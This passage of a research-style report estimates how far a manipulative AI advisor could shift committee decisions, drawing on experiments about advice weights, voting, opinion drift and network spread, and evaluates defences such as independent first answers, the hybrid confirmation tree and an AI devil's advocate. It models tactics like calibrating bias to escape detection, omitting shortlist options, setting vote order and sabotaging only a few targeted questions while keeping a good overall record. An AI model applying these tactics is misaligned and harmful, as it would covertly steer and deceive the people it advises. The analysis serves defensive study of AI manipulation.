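A group can also respond to the same advice twice. Suppose the members adjust their own answers with a weight of 0.36, and the committee then looks at the advice again and moves its joint answer 0.23 of the remaining distance. That leaves 0.64 × 0.77, or 0.49, of the original distance, so the combined weight is 0.51. This assumes the committee treats the advice as new the second time, which a careful committee would not do.

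### Weights for AI advice

Most of the evidence on these weights comes from human advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured something very close to what the formula needs for AI advice. The study asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on the portfolio's simulated performance. Participants then saw one of two AI-recommended portfolios, one riskier than the other, and could revise their own.

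On average, the difference between the final portfolios was 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 43). Because the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, this figure measures how much changing the AI's advice affects people's decisions. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

Neither recommendation was manipulative, but someone who wanted savers to take more risk could have given everyone the riskier one. The change would have been hard to see in return per unit of risk, a common measure of investment quality, because that measure did not differ detectably between the two sets of final portfolios.

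About a fifth of the participants didn't revise their portfolios at all. If three participants decided independently, the chance that none would revise would be under 1 percent. An advisor's effect on a group is therefore more predictable than its effect on one person, even when it isn't larger.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how much the estimated weight people give to advice depends on how researchers calculate it. In the study, 69 people on a university course played city managers who made forecasts, such as how many organisations would apply for a grant. When the researchers averaged each person's weights, the weight for advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI was 0.38. When they fitted a single weight to all the answers, it was 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.79. The second method counts answers more heavily when the advice was far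 from the person's first forecast. It may therefore better estimate the influence of a manipulative advisor, whose advice will often be far from people's own answers, but it rests on only two forecasts per person.

| Source of the weight | Weight | Shift from a 10-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that had agreed on an answer, human advice | 0.23 | 2.3 points |
| Individuals, mostly human advice | 0.36 | 3.6 points |
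| Individuals, advisor described as good | 0.48 | 4.8 points |
| Individuals adjust at 0.36, then the group at 0.23 | 0.51 | 5.1 points |
| Individuals, AI advice on pensions | 0.37 | 3.7 points |
| Individuals, ChatGPT's advice in Osaka | 0.51 to 0.59 | 5.1 to 5.9 points |
| Individuals, city AI's advice on forecasts | 0.38 to 0.65 | 3.8 to 6.5 points |

When the forecasters saw advice from both the city's AI and a personal AI, they gave the city's AI a weight of 0.37 and the personal AI a weight of 0.28. An attacker who biased the advice of both by 10 points could therefore move a forecast by 6.5 points, compared with 2.8 points for one who controlled only the personal AI.

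No experiment has measured how much weight a group gives to an AI's numerical advice after agreeing on an answer. Pairs give human advice about a third less weight than individuals do. If groups discount AI advice by the same proportion, the pension figure would fall from 0.37 to about 0.25.

### Majority votes

Now suppose that the committee votes on whether to hire the contractor the AI secretly favours. Each of the three members votes for this contractor with probability p, independently of the others. The contractor wins if all three vote for it, which has a probability of p³, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p). Together, these give

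chance that the contractor wins = 3p² − 2p³

If the AI raises p, each member's chance of voting for the contractor, from 0.10 to 0.20, the contractor's chance of winning rises from 2.8 to 10.4 percent. That increase of 7.6 percentage points is smaller than the 10-point increase for each member. If the AI raises p from 0.40 to 0.60, the contractor's chance of winning rises from 35.2 to 64.8 percent, which is almost 30 points, compared with 20 for each member.

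Voting dampens a push when most members would vote the same way regardless, because one converted member can't change the result. It amplifies a push when the committee is closely divided, because one vote often decides the result. In a committee of three, voting amplifies small pushes when p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 and dampens them outside that range. Both effects are stronger in larger committees. With eleven members, increasing p from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the contractor's chance from 0.03 to 1.2 percent, while increasing p from 0.40 to 0.60 raises it from 25 to 75 percent.

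Dampening is less reassuring when the option the advisor pushes would be a disaster. A rise from 2.8 to 10.4 percent makes the disaster almost four times as likely, even though the increase is only 7.6 percentage points.

### From the following rate to the vote

How far the AI can move p depends on how often members follow its advice when they would have chosen differently. Suppose a member would vote for the favoured contractor with probability q without advice, and follows conflicting advice with probability f. If the AI recommends the favoured contractor, p becomes q + f(1 − q). If an honest AI had recommended the rival instead, p would have been q(1 − f). Manipulation therefore shifts p by f, whatever the value of q.

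The table applies this to a committee of three. Each cell shows the contractor's chance of winning with an honest AI that recommends the rival and with a manipulative AI that recommends the contractor.

| Following rate | 10% of members would favour the contractor without advice | 50% would |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% → 19% | 35% → 65% |
| 0.4 | 1% → 44% | 22% → 78% |

At a following rate of 0.4, even an option that few members liked has a serious chance of being chosen. The calculation probably overestimates that chance, because it applies the same following rate to people who are sure of their choice as to people who are unsure.

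The experiment with index funds provides measured values for p. Individuals chose the worse provider 12.8 percent of the time when the chatbot promoted the better one, and 65.6 percent when it promoted the worse one. If three such people each consulted the chatbot and then voted without discussion, the majority would choose the worse provider 4.5 percent of the time when the chatbot promoted the better one and 72.6 percent when it promoted the worse one. The shift would be 68 percentage points for the group, compared with 53 for individuals. The participants had weak preferences and little to lose, so this estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

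### Why a larger committee may not help

According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided that its members vote independently and are each right more than half the time. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) examines the case where all the voters listen to the same outside advisor. The guarantee fails once the rate at which members follow the advisor exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much more likely members are to choose the right option than a wrong one.

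When a group chooses between two options and the AI recommends the wrong one, members who are right 60 percent of the time on their own and follow the AI at rate f will each be right with probability 0.6 × (1 − f). This falls below one half when f is more than one sixth, and the experiments described earlier found much higher following rates. If members are right 80 percent of the time on their own, the threshold rises to 0.375.

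Once the AI's influence makes each member right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose that members are right 60 percent of the time on their own and follow the AI 40 percent of the time. Without the AI, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of three and 75 percent in a group of eleven. When the AI pushes the wrong option, those figures fall to 30 and 17 percent.

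*Odds Law* (2026) states that, however many people vote, the majority's error rate can't fall below the probability that a shared influence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the AI pushes a wrong option on 5 percent of questions, and members follow it often enough to make each of them probably wrong, a very large committee will be wrong on those questions.

Karge shows that, when the advisor and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the rate at which voters follow the advisor. At the threshold of one sixth, the correlation is less than 0.03. An organisation that saw such a weak correlation in its voting records could easily conclude that its members were voting independently.

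### Other ways of reaching a decision

Not every group decides by majority. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed experiments on whether groups or individuals are more biased and found no general pattern. Their calculations suggest that the answer depends most on how the group turns its members' views into a decision. The table applies several decision rules to a committee of three.

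| How the committee decides | p rises from 10% to 20% | p rises from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The majority wins | 2.8% → 10.4% | 35.2% → 64.8% |
| One randomly chosen member decides | 10% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| Any option with a supporter is equally likely to win | 13.6% → 24.8% | 42.4% → 57.6% |
| One opponent is enough to defeat the pushed option | 0.1% → 0.8% | 6.4% → 21.6% |
| One supporter is enough to carry it | 27.1% → 48.8% | 78.4% → 93.6% |

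Kerr and colleagues report that majority rule has the widest support in experiments, especially for questions of taste, politics or ethics that have no demonstrably correct answer. Groups may treat every option that has a supporter as equally good when members care little about the result or want to keep the peace.

A single opponent can be enough to stop a group from choosing the option the advisor is pushing when that option is demonstrably wrong, as with a faulty proof. But what counts as a demonstration depends on what the members accept. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo's inquisitors, who shared a standard of correctness that his evidence could not overturn. A committee that accepts "the AI says so" as proof would be in the last row of the table, where one supporter who has the AI's answer can win over the group.

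The same analysis bears on an older claim that juries are less influenced than single jurors by information they should ignore. According to *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999), this should hold only for relatively extreme cases. In those cases, p is near 0 or 1, where majority voting dampens such influence.

### What discussion does to independence

The majority formula assumes that each member decides separately whether to follow the AI, which is not true when members discuss the decision. If everyone ends up agreeing with whoever speaks first, the committee behaves like a single person, and the option the AI pushes wins with probability p. Voting then no longer protects the committee when p is low, but it also no longer amplifies the AI's influence when the committee is divided.

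Members can also be swayed together without talking, because the AI makes a strong case on some questions and a weak one on others. Suppose p is 0.4 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest. The formula gives 10.4 percent for the average p of 0.2, but the committee will choose the pushed option 17.6 percent of the time.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) explains the pattern by the shape of the majority curve, which bends upward below one half and downward above it. Variation that all members share therefore raises low chances of winning and lowers high ones. The paper also shows that requiring more votes for approval does not change the shared part of the voters' errors. This part of the mathematics applies to people as well as AI agents.

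Discussion can change each member's p as well as link their votes. One member may lower everyone's p by explaining why the AI is wrong, or raise it by repeating the AI's best argument. The formula can't predict which will happen.

### Limits set by distance and detection

According to the formula, an advisor could shift a decision as far as it liked by exaggerating more. Two things limit this.

People often give less weight to advice that is far from their own view, so each extra point of bias has less effect. In the earlier example, a member moved 5 points toward advice 10 points away and 12 points toward advice 40 points away. The extra 30 points of distance added only 7 points of movement, or 0.23 per point, which is less than the weight at either distance (0.5 and 0.3). Multiplying a large bias by an average weight can therefore overstate the shift. The pension experiment avoided this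 problem by comparing two recommendations directly.

The other limit is detection. As an invented example, suppose that each point of bias adds 2 percentage points to the chance that one person notices the bias and ignores the AI. At a weight of 0.4, the expected shift is 0.4 × b × (1 − 0.02b), where b is the bias in points. The shift peaks at 5 points, when the bias is 25 points. More bias than that reduces the expected shift because the added risk of detection outweighs the effect of the exaggeration.

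A committee of three does better if one suspicious member can persuade the others to ignore the AI. With the same individual chances of detection, the advisor's best bias falls to 12.5 points and the expected shift to 2.1. But in the experiments with individuals, people seldom noticed the persuasion, and a lone objector may fail to convince the others.

### Repeated exposure

The calculations so far treat the members' own first answers as fixed. Over many decisions, a biased AI can change those too.

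In the main experiment of Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. After each answer, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI had been trained on answers from people who leaned slightly towards "sad", and it chose "sad" about 65 percent of the time.

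Participants changed their answer 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed with them. The first answers they gave, before seeing the AI's, also changed. They chose "sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the AI and 61.4 percent of the time in the last block of their 300 rounds with it, which narrowed the gap between their original rate and the AI's by about three quarters. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

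Participants' bias did not grow when they saw other people's answers instead of the AI's. Those people were less biased than the AI, which may explain part of the difference. But believing the advice came from an AI also had an effect, since participants who thought the same AI was a person picked up less of its bias.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) found a similar drift in a medical task. People who received biased advice gave steadily higher estimates of dengue, even before they saw the advice on a new case. Unbiased advice had the opposite effect and reduced error.

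If members' first answers have already drifted by d points in the AI's direction, the group shift becomes

(1 − w) × d + w × b

With a weight of 0.36, a bias of 10 points and a drift of 5 points, the shift is 6.8 points, compared with 3.6 without the drift. An experiment that measured only the change from first to final answer would miss the drift. The drift would also make the advice look closer to the members' own views, and so less suspicious.

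Drift can also distort experiments that give the same people honest advice in some rounds and biased advice in others, because the effect of the biased advice carries over to the honest rounds. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes that such spillovers can bias estimates of an AI's average effect, and that researchers lack a common framework for measuring effects that change with exposure.

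Drift and loss of trust have opposite effects on how far an AI can shift a team's decision. A team will rely on the AI less if it learns that the AI was wrong, but may come to share the AI's bias if it never finds out.

### How small biases spread between people

An AI can also influence people who never consult it. Suppose only one committee member sees the biased advice, moves 3.6 points, and presents the resulting estimate as their own. If the other two give that estimate a weight of 0.3, they each move 1.1 points, and the committee's average moves 1.9 points instead of the 1.2 points it would move if they ignored the estimate. The other two have no reason to suspect an AI's influence, because the estimate came from a colleague.

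In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread when an AI edits what people write to one another. They asked nine language models to improve or draft social media posts on 13 disputed topics while keeping the writer's meaning. The models still tended to push posts in particular directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

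The researchers then built a mathematical model in which people repeatedly update their opinions. Each person gives a weight of λ to their original opinion and the rest to what they hear from others, after the AI has edited it. The editing keeps a share m of each opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own position. Suppose everyone is equally stubborn and people's influence on one another is evenly balanced. The long-run shift in average opinion is then the bias that the AI adds in a single round of editing, multiplied by

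(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3 and the AI keeps 90 percent of each opinion, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. An AI that at first adds 2 points to every message would eventually move the average by 3.8 points. The shift grows because people pass on opinions the AI has already moved, and the AI moves them again. After three rounds, which is more realistic for a committee meeting, the shift would be 2.8 points. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9, so the eventual shift is slightly smaller than the AI's initial push.

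In simulations on data from real social networks, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias in the most extreme case. A large multiple of a small bias can still be a modest shift. The simulated users also can't leave the network or learn that an AI is editing their messages.

The biases in the edited posts were accidental, but an operator could add one on purpose. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts, and found that its explanations leaned towards the anti-abortion side. They traced this mainly to one line in the instructions, which encouraged the model to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line, the lean was no longer statistically significant.

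*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) reports that average opinion in simulated networks moved further as the agents' bias increased. On vaccine mandates, it moved even when the bias was zero. To measure how much a hidden aim shifted opinion, a researcher would have to subtract that movement.

Evidence from people is scarcer. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites studies in which an AI's influence carried over into later conversations between people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people and AI agents worked in changing pairs for 40 rounds, each trying to describe an abstract shape the same way as their partner. When AI agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61 percent of the words in the final descriptions.

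The agents' influence depended on their numbers. When they made up an eighth of the group, they tended to adapt to the people, although there were too few of them to be sure. When they made up a third or more, people adapted to them more than they adapted to people. People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AIs, but accepted it as it became the group's norm. Agents instructed to keep their own wording had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less. A manipulative agent might therefore have to concede minor points to get a united decision.

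Describing a shape involves no strong opinions or interests, so people probably gave way more easily than they would over a contract.

### Influence that the formulas leave out

An AI that argues its case can increase how much weight people give its advice or how often they follow it, so figures from experiments where the AI gave only an answer may be too low for conversations. Experiments with persuasive chatbots capture some of this effect, but only for individuals.

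An AI can also shift a decision by leaving out an option. Suppose the committee would choose a certain contractor half the time if it were on the shortlist. The AI draws up the shortlist and omits it, and each of the three members has a 20 percent chance of noticing and adding it back. At least one will do so 49 percent of the time, so the contractor's chance falls from 50 to about 24 percent. That estimate is optimistic if only one member knows the contractor, since Kerr and colleagues cite research in which groups seldom discussed facts that only one member knew.

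The order of votes can decide the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one member of a committee ranks three contractors A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the committee votes on A and B first, A beats B and then loses to C. If it votes on B and C first, B beats C and then loses to A. An AI that sets the agenda can therefore choose the winner even if its measured weight of advice is zero.

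Small shifts can add up over many decisions. If an AI raises a contractor's share of each of 100 $1 million budgets by 3.6 percentage points, the contractor gains $3.6 million in total. If that share normally varies by about 10 points between budgets, the shift won't stand out in any single one. An auditor who knew what the average share should be would need to check about 60 budgets to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

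### Comparison with observed groups

The AI facilitators in the charity experiment shifted one charity's share by up to 5.5 points, which is within the range of the numerical estimates. If this exploratory result holds up, it suggests that shifts of this size can occur in real groups. It doesn't confirm the formula, because the facilitators had no hidden aim and recommended no figure.

The student teams that chose a pilot provide a rough comparison for choices between options. They picked the best candidate 39 percentage points more often when a fully informed AI recommended that candidate than when a partly informed one recommended a wrong candidate. The difference falls between the 17 and 57 points that the voting table gives for following rates of 0.2 and 0.4, but it also includes the effects of the missing facts and of replacing a human member with the AI. Most of the difference came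 from losing good advice, since teams with the wrong recommendation did about as well as teams without an AI.

### The range and what drives it

For a numerical decision, a reasonable starting point is to assume that the advice is biased by 10 points and that all three group members see it and give it a weight of 0.4. This shifts the group's decision by 4 points. The table changes one input at a time.

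| Input | Values | Group shift |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the bias | 5 to 20 points | 2.0 to 8.0 points |
| Weight of advice | 0.23 to 0.65 | 2.3 to 6.5 points |
| Earlier drift in members' own answers | 0 to 5 points | 4.0 to 7.0 points |
| Members who see the advice | one to three | 1.3 to 4.0 points |
| Chance that the committee detects the bias and ignores the AI | 38% to 0% | 2.5 to 4.0 points |

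The 38 percent in the last row is the earlier estimate for three members facing the book chatbot that hid its intent.

In most of these cases, a 10-point bias would shift the group's decision by about 2 to 7 points. The size of the bias matters most, but it is also the input with the least evidence. Researchers have measured the weight of advice hundreds of times, but have seldom tested how far an advisor can exaggerate before a group stops listening.

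In a majority vote of three, the group shift depends most on the rate at which members follow the AI. When half the members would favour the AI's option anyway, raising this rate from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the shift from 30 to 57 percentage points. With the rate held at 0.2, raising the share who would favour the option anyway from 10 to 50 percent increases the shift only from 17 to 30 points. The following rate is also likely to vary more between situations than the weight of advice does, because it depends on how sure the members are, whether they can check the answer and how well the AI argues.

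## Keeping human judgements independent of the AI's advice

If people write down their answer before they see the AI's advice, the advice can't influence that answer. The written answer also serves as a baseline for measuring the advice's influence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that without a baseline, people who followed the AI look the same as people who already agreed with it.

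In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for example, pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both on their own and with an AI's estimate. They gave the AI's estimate a mean weight of 0.51. Comparison with their independent estimates also showed that they moved toward the AI's figure whether this made them more accurate or less.

A baseline excludes only the influence of the AI's advice on the current question. If people have seen the AI's biased answers to earlier questions, their own first answers may already have drifted toward that bias. And if the AI wrote the briefing paper or drew up the shortlist, it has already influenced people before they see its recommendation.

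### Answering before seeing the advice

*Thinking Twice* (2026) proposes having people answer first as a chance to reflect before they see the AI's advice, but they may also cling to a wrong answer once they have given it.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice on individuals. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was correct on 92.5 percent of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's advice alongside half of the pairs and could request it for the rest, which they did 27 percent of the time. Having to ask made them less accurate when the AI was right and slightly more accurate when it was wrong, though the gain could be due to chance.

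In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They kept their answer 84 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can stop people from following wrong advice, but can also lead them to ignore more correct advice.

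The final results of the second experiment don't quite fit that conclusion. The table shows how often people were right, based on the reported share of each type of decision.

| | First answers, before any advice | Final answers, advice after a conflicting first answer | Final answers, advice shown with the faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 88.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| AI was right | 89.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
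| AI was wrong | 74.4% | 62.4% | 71.7% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of showing advice. But when the AI was wrong, people did better if they had seen its advice from the start. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to people whose first answer matched the AI's mistake, so that nothing prompted them to reconsider. That can't be the whole explanation, because people made those mistakes before seeing any advice, and seeing wrong advice from the start added few others. Delayed advice did more harm when it contradicted people who had been right, because some of them switched to the AI's wrong answer. The AI made so few mistakes that the last row is based on only 258 decisions in each column.

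*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi's doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, compared the two orders for a numerical judgement. About 40 people in Britain estimated the asking prices of London homes from photographs and descriptions. For 20 homes they answered alone, for 20 they had an estimate from Google's Gemini on the same screen, and for 20 they answered first and then saw Gemini's estimate.

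| | Average error | Average distance from Gemini's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | £125,000 | £129,000 |
| Gemini's estimate shown at once | £85,000 | £39,000 |
| Own estimate first, then Gemini's | £79,000 | £44,000 |

Introzzi had expected people to rely on Gemini more when they saw its estimate right away, but neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly between the two orders. In both, people's estimates ended up about two thirds closer to Gemini's than when they worked alone. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Some individuals also relied on Gemini more in one order, and some in the other.

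Part of the contrast between the two studies comes from how they measured reliance. In the face-matching experiment, people given delayed advice saw it only when they had just disagreed with it, so they were bound to agree with it less often than people who saw it every time. The tasks also differed, since people could move a price estimate part of the way toward the advice but could only keep or reverse a yes-or-no answer. Gemini also gave reasons for its estimates, while the face-matching AI gave only a verdict.

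How much people already knew may matter most. Their first answers about faces were right 88 percent of the time. Their first guesses about homes worth £250,000 to £750,000 were off by £125,000 on average, so they had little reason to stick to those guesses.

An experiment on shopping also suggests that a first answer protects people only if they have good grounds for it. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products, such as a camera, from the description. They then read customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The summary influenced them less when they had already read the reviews. Having read the reviews can explain this difference, but recording a rating can't, because everyone did that before seeing the summary. This is a reason for a team to read the source documents before an AI's summary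 of them, rather than only writing down a first impression.

### When having an opinion gets in the way

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that people use advice better when they have no opinion of their own. Students estimated the calories in foods with the help of earlier participants' estimates, so all the advice came from people. In the first study, half of the 67 students were told what the food was, wrote down an estimate and then saw five others. The other half saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, such as "K", and had to rely on those.

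The students who didn't know the food were more accurate but less confident in their answers. Their average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food. They weighted the six estimates fairly evenly, while the students who knew the food kept their own first estimate more than half the time. A simple average of the six estimates would have been more accurate than either group, with an error of 55 calories.

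Writing down an estimate doesn't seem to have caused the problem. In a second study, students who knew the food saw six estimates without first recording their own, and their average error was again 76. People evidently form an opinion as soon as they know the question. A team that asks its members to write down their opinions may therefore gain a baseline without losing much accuracy.

In a third study, some students made an estimate from the advice alone before learning what the food was. They then changed their estimate in about 80 percent of cases but were still more accurate than students who had known the food from the start. So it can be better to hear the advice first when it is honest and comes from several people.

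That doesn't carry over to a single AI advisor, because the students benefited from six people's errors partly cancelling out. If one of the six had secretly added 60 calories, a student who weighted them all evenly would have raised their estimate by only 10. A person with only one advisor and no estimate of their own has nothing to compare the advice with, and would take on the full 60. They would also take on the full error if all six advisors were copies of one biased model.

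### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another approach is never to show people the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a procedure in which a person and an AI each choose an option independently. If they agree, their choice becomes the decision. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without the AI's advice. When all errors are independent, each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the procedure is right with probability

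h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the AI is wrong, and the third covers cases where only the first person is wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* compares this tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending. The researchers simulated the tree, rather than running live teams, by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI. They compared the results with those of individuals who had seen the AI's advice.

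The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 overall. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, so part of the gain may come from the extra human judgement. It also did better than ordinary advice at every level of individual skill, though people paired with a poor second judge would have done slightly better with AI advice. An organisation that adopts the tree should therefore put its best judges second, where they also have fewer cases to decide.

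The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right:

| When the first answer and the AI disagreed | One person with AI advice | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final decision was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: final decision was right | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer. This protected them from the AI's mistakes, but it also led them to reject correct advice. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend, but often made the AI's mistake independently, because questions that mislead an AI are often hard for people too.

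Over all cases, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53 percent of the time. A manipulative AI could easily stay above that level and still give wrong answers on the few questions that matter to its goal.

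Keeping human judgements independent can also reduce accuracy when the AI is good. On all six datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone, though it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points with 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements.

### What happens on the questions an AI targets

If a manipulative AI always backs the wrong option on the questions it targets, the tree reaches the right decision only when both people disagree with the AI. If each person independently errs 20 percent of the time, both are right 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the tree gets 36 percent of those questions wrong. In 20 percent of cases, the first person gives the same wrong answer as the AI and no second person is consulted. In the other 16 percent, the first person is right but the second is wrong.

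Now suppose one person sees the AI's advice and abandons a conflicting answer half the time. This person starts with the right answer 80 percent of the time and keeps it in half of those cases, so they end up wrong 60 percent of the time. The table adds an honest AI that always backs the right answer, so the difference between the columns is the shift caused by manipulation. The 20 percent initial error rate and the 50 percent chance of abandoning a conflicting answer are illustrative, not measured.

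| | Errors with an honest AI | Errors with a manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the advice | 10% | 60% |
| Three people who each see the advice, then vote | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 4% | 36% |
| Three people who vote without AI | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The tree limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the AI still has one of up to three votes. The three people who vote without AI are safe from this AI, but they lose the benefit of honest advice. The figures also depend on people making errors independently. If both people in the tree always made the same mistakes, the tree would err only 20 percent of the time, the same as one person alone.

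In this example the tree does much better against wrong advice than one advised person, but on the ten datasets it did worse. When the AI is wrong, the tree errs less often than the advised person if the share of right answers that people abandon is higher than their own error rate, and more often if it is lower. Their own error rate is 20 percent in the example. In the datasets, people abandoned 20 percent of their right answers after seeing wrong advice, but the second person in the tree was wrong 53 percent of the time.

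So the tree protects best on questions that people can answer well alone but where an advisor could easily talk them out of their answer. Most of the AIs in the ten datasets gave a prediction without arguing for it, and a chatbot that argues can be harder to resist. In the trick-puzzle experiments described earlier, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, it seems to have changed about 59 percent of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

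A good average record could also hide the tree's weakness. Suppose an AI always recommends the wrong option on a targeted 5 percent of questions and is right 90 percent of the time on the rest. With the same people, the tree is wrong 8.6 percent of the time overall, compared with 10.4 percent for three people voting without AI. It also needs about 1.3 human judgements per question, compared with 2.3 for a human vote that stops once two people agree. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy and the number of human judgements would choose the tree, although it is wrong more than three times as often as the human vote on the targeted questions. A human vote might still be worth the extra judgements for the largest contracts, where someone has most to gain from manipulation.

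### Independent judgements in a team

Before consulting an AI, a road committee could have each member read the contractors' bids and privately write down a choice or an estimate. Similarly, European Union guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently.

The evidence for having people answer privately first comes mainly from groups without AI. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people decided one after another and early opinions locked the group into the wrong choice. In the German experiments described earlier, pairs who first wrote down their own estimates separately were more accurate than pairs who began by talking. In the experiments with AI, researchers collected private answers mainly to measure how they changed. None of these experiments compared groups that gave private answers with groups that didn't.

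The committee could then agree on a provisional decision before consulting the AI. Pairs that have already agreed weigh human advice roughly a third less than individuals do, but the only direct test of agreeing first with AI advice involved seven groups. Agreeing first will also lead the committee to reject some good advice, so it makes more sense when someone might have a hidden interest in the decision than when the AI's accuracy is the main concern.

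Someone who has no opinion of their own could combine the estimates. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel give the example of a panel of doctors who wrote guidelines on gallbladder surgery. The panel's administrator could not express an opinion and used a formula to average the members' views. The example involves human advice, so applying it to an AI is an inference. If the AI's estimate counts as one of four, alongside those of three committee members, a 10-point bias in it moves the average by 2.5 points, compared with 4 points if the members see the estimate and give it a weight of 0.4.

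The committee should also record every change of mind after the AI's advice and the reason for it, because nobody can tell from the final decision alone how much the AI influenced it. Once the committee knows which choices were right, it can sort the record into the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* distinguishes: members kept a right answer despite wrong advice, abandoned a right answer for wrong advice, adopted correct advice, or kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. The committee is deferring too much if most of its errors are right answers that members abandoned, and too little if most are wrong answers that they kept.

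Researchers routinely use such records to measure an AI's influence, but the experiments described so far didn't test whether keeping one makes a team harder to manipulate. A record could at least reveal a pattern before anyone knows how the contracts turned out. Suppose the committee changes its choice on six contracts after hearing the AI, and all six changes favour the same contractor. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt that contractor, all six would help it by chance only once in 64 times. The pattern doesn't prove manipulation, because the contractor may simply be good, but the committee would know which recommendations to investigate.

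## Challenging, labelling and checking the AI's advice

After an AI gives advice, a team can argue against it, compare it with other advice or check it against the facts. These practices help if they make people reject more wrong advice without rejecting much right advice.

That is hard to achieve when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI gives the right advice on 95 questions out of 100 and pushes the wrong option on the other five. If a practice makes the team reject an extra 2 percent of the right advice, it causes about two new errors and must stop about two of the five manipulated recommendations to offset them. The practice could still be worthwhile if errors on the manipulated questions do the most harm, but general suspicion causes more errors when the AI is right more often.

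### An AI that argues against the advice

A devil's advocate argues against a proposal to test it. People can find the role uncomfortable because they may lose their colleagues' goodwill, a risk an AI doesn't face. People also often argue less convincingly for views they don't hold.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, used a chatbot running GPT-3.5 as the devil's advocate. As in their earlier comparison of groups and individuals, online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three. Each participant made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case with the group by text and predicted again. The majority view became the group's decision.

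Twenty-four of the groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, the chatbot opposed either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and replied to members who defended the view it opposed.

Accuracy improved significantly only with the version that joined the discussion and opposed the AI's prediction. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong decisions is at most about 7 percentage points. The evidence is weak because the result barely passed the significance test (p = 0.047) and was one of four comparisons.

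No version significantly reduced acceptance of wrong predictions. The version that only posted criticisms of the AI may have increased acceptance of correct ones (p = 0.062), perhaps because advice seems more convincing after a weak objection fails to refute it.

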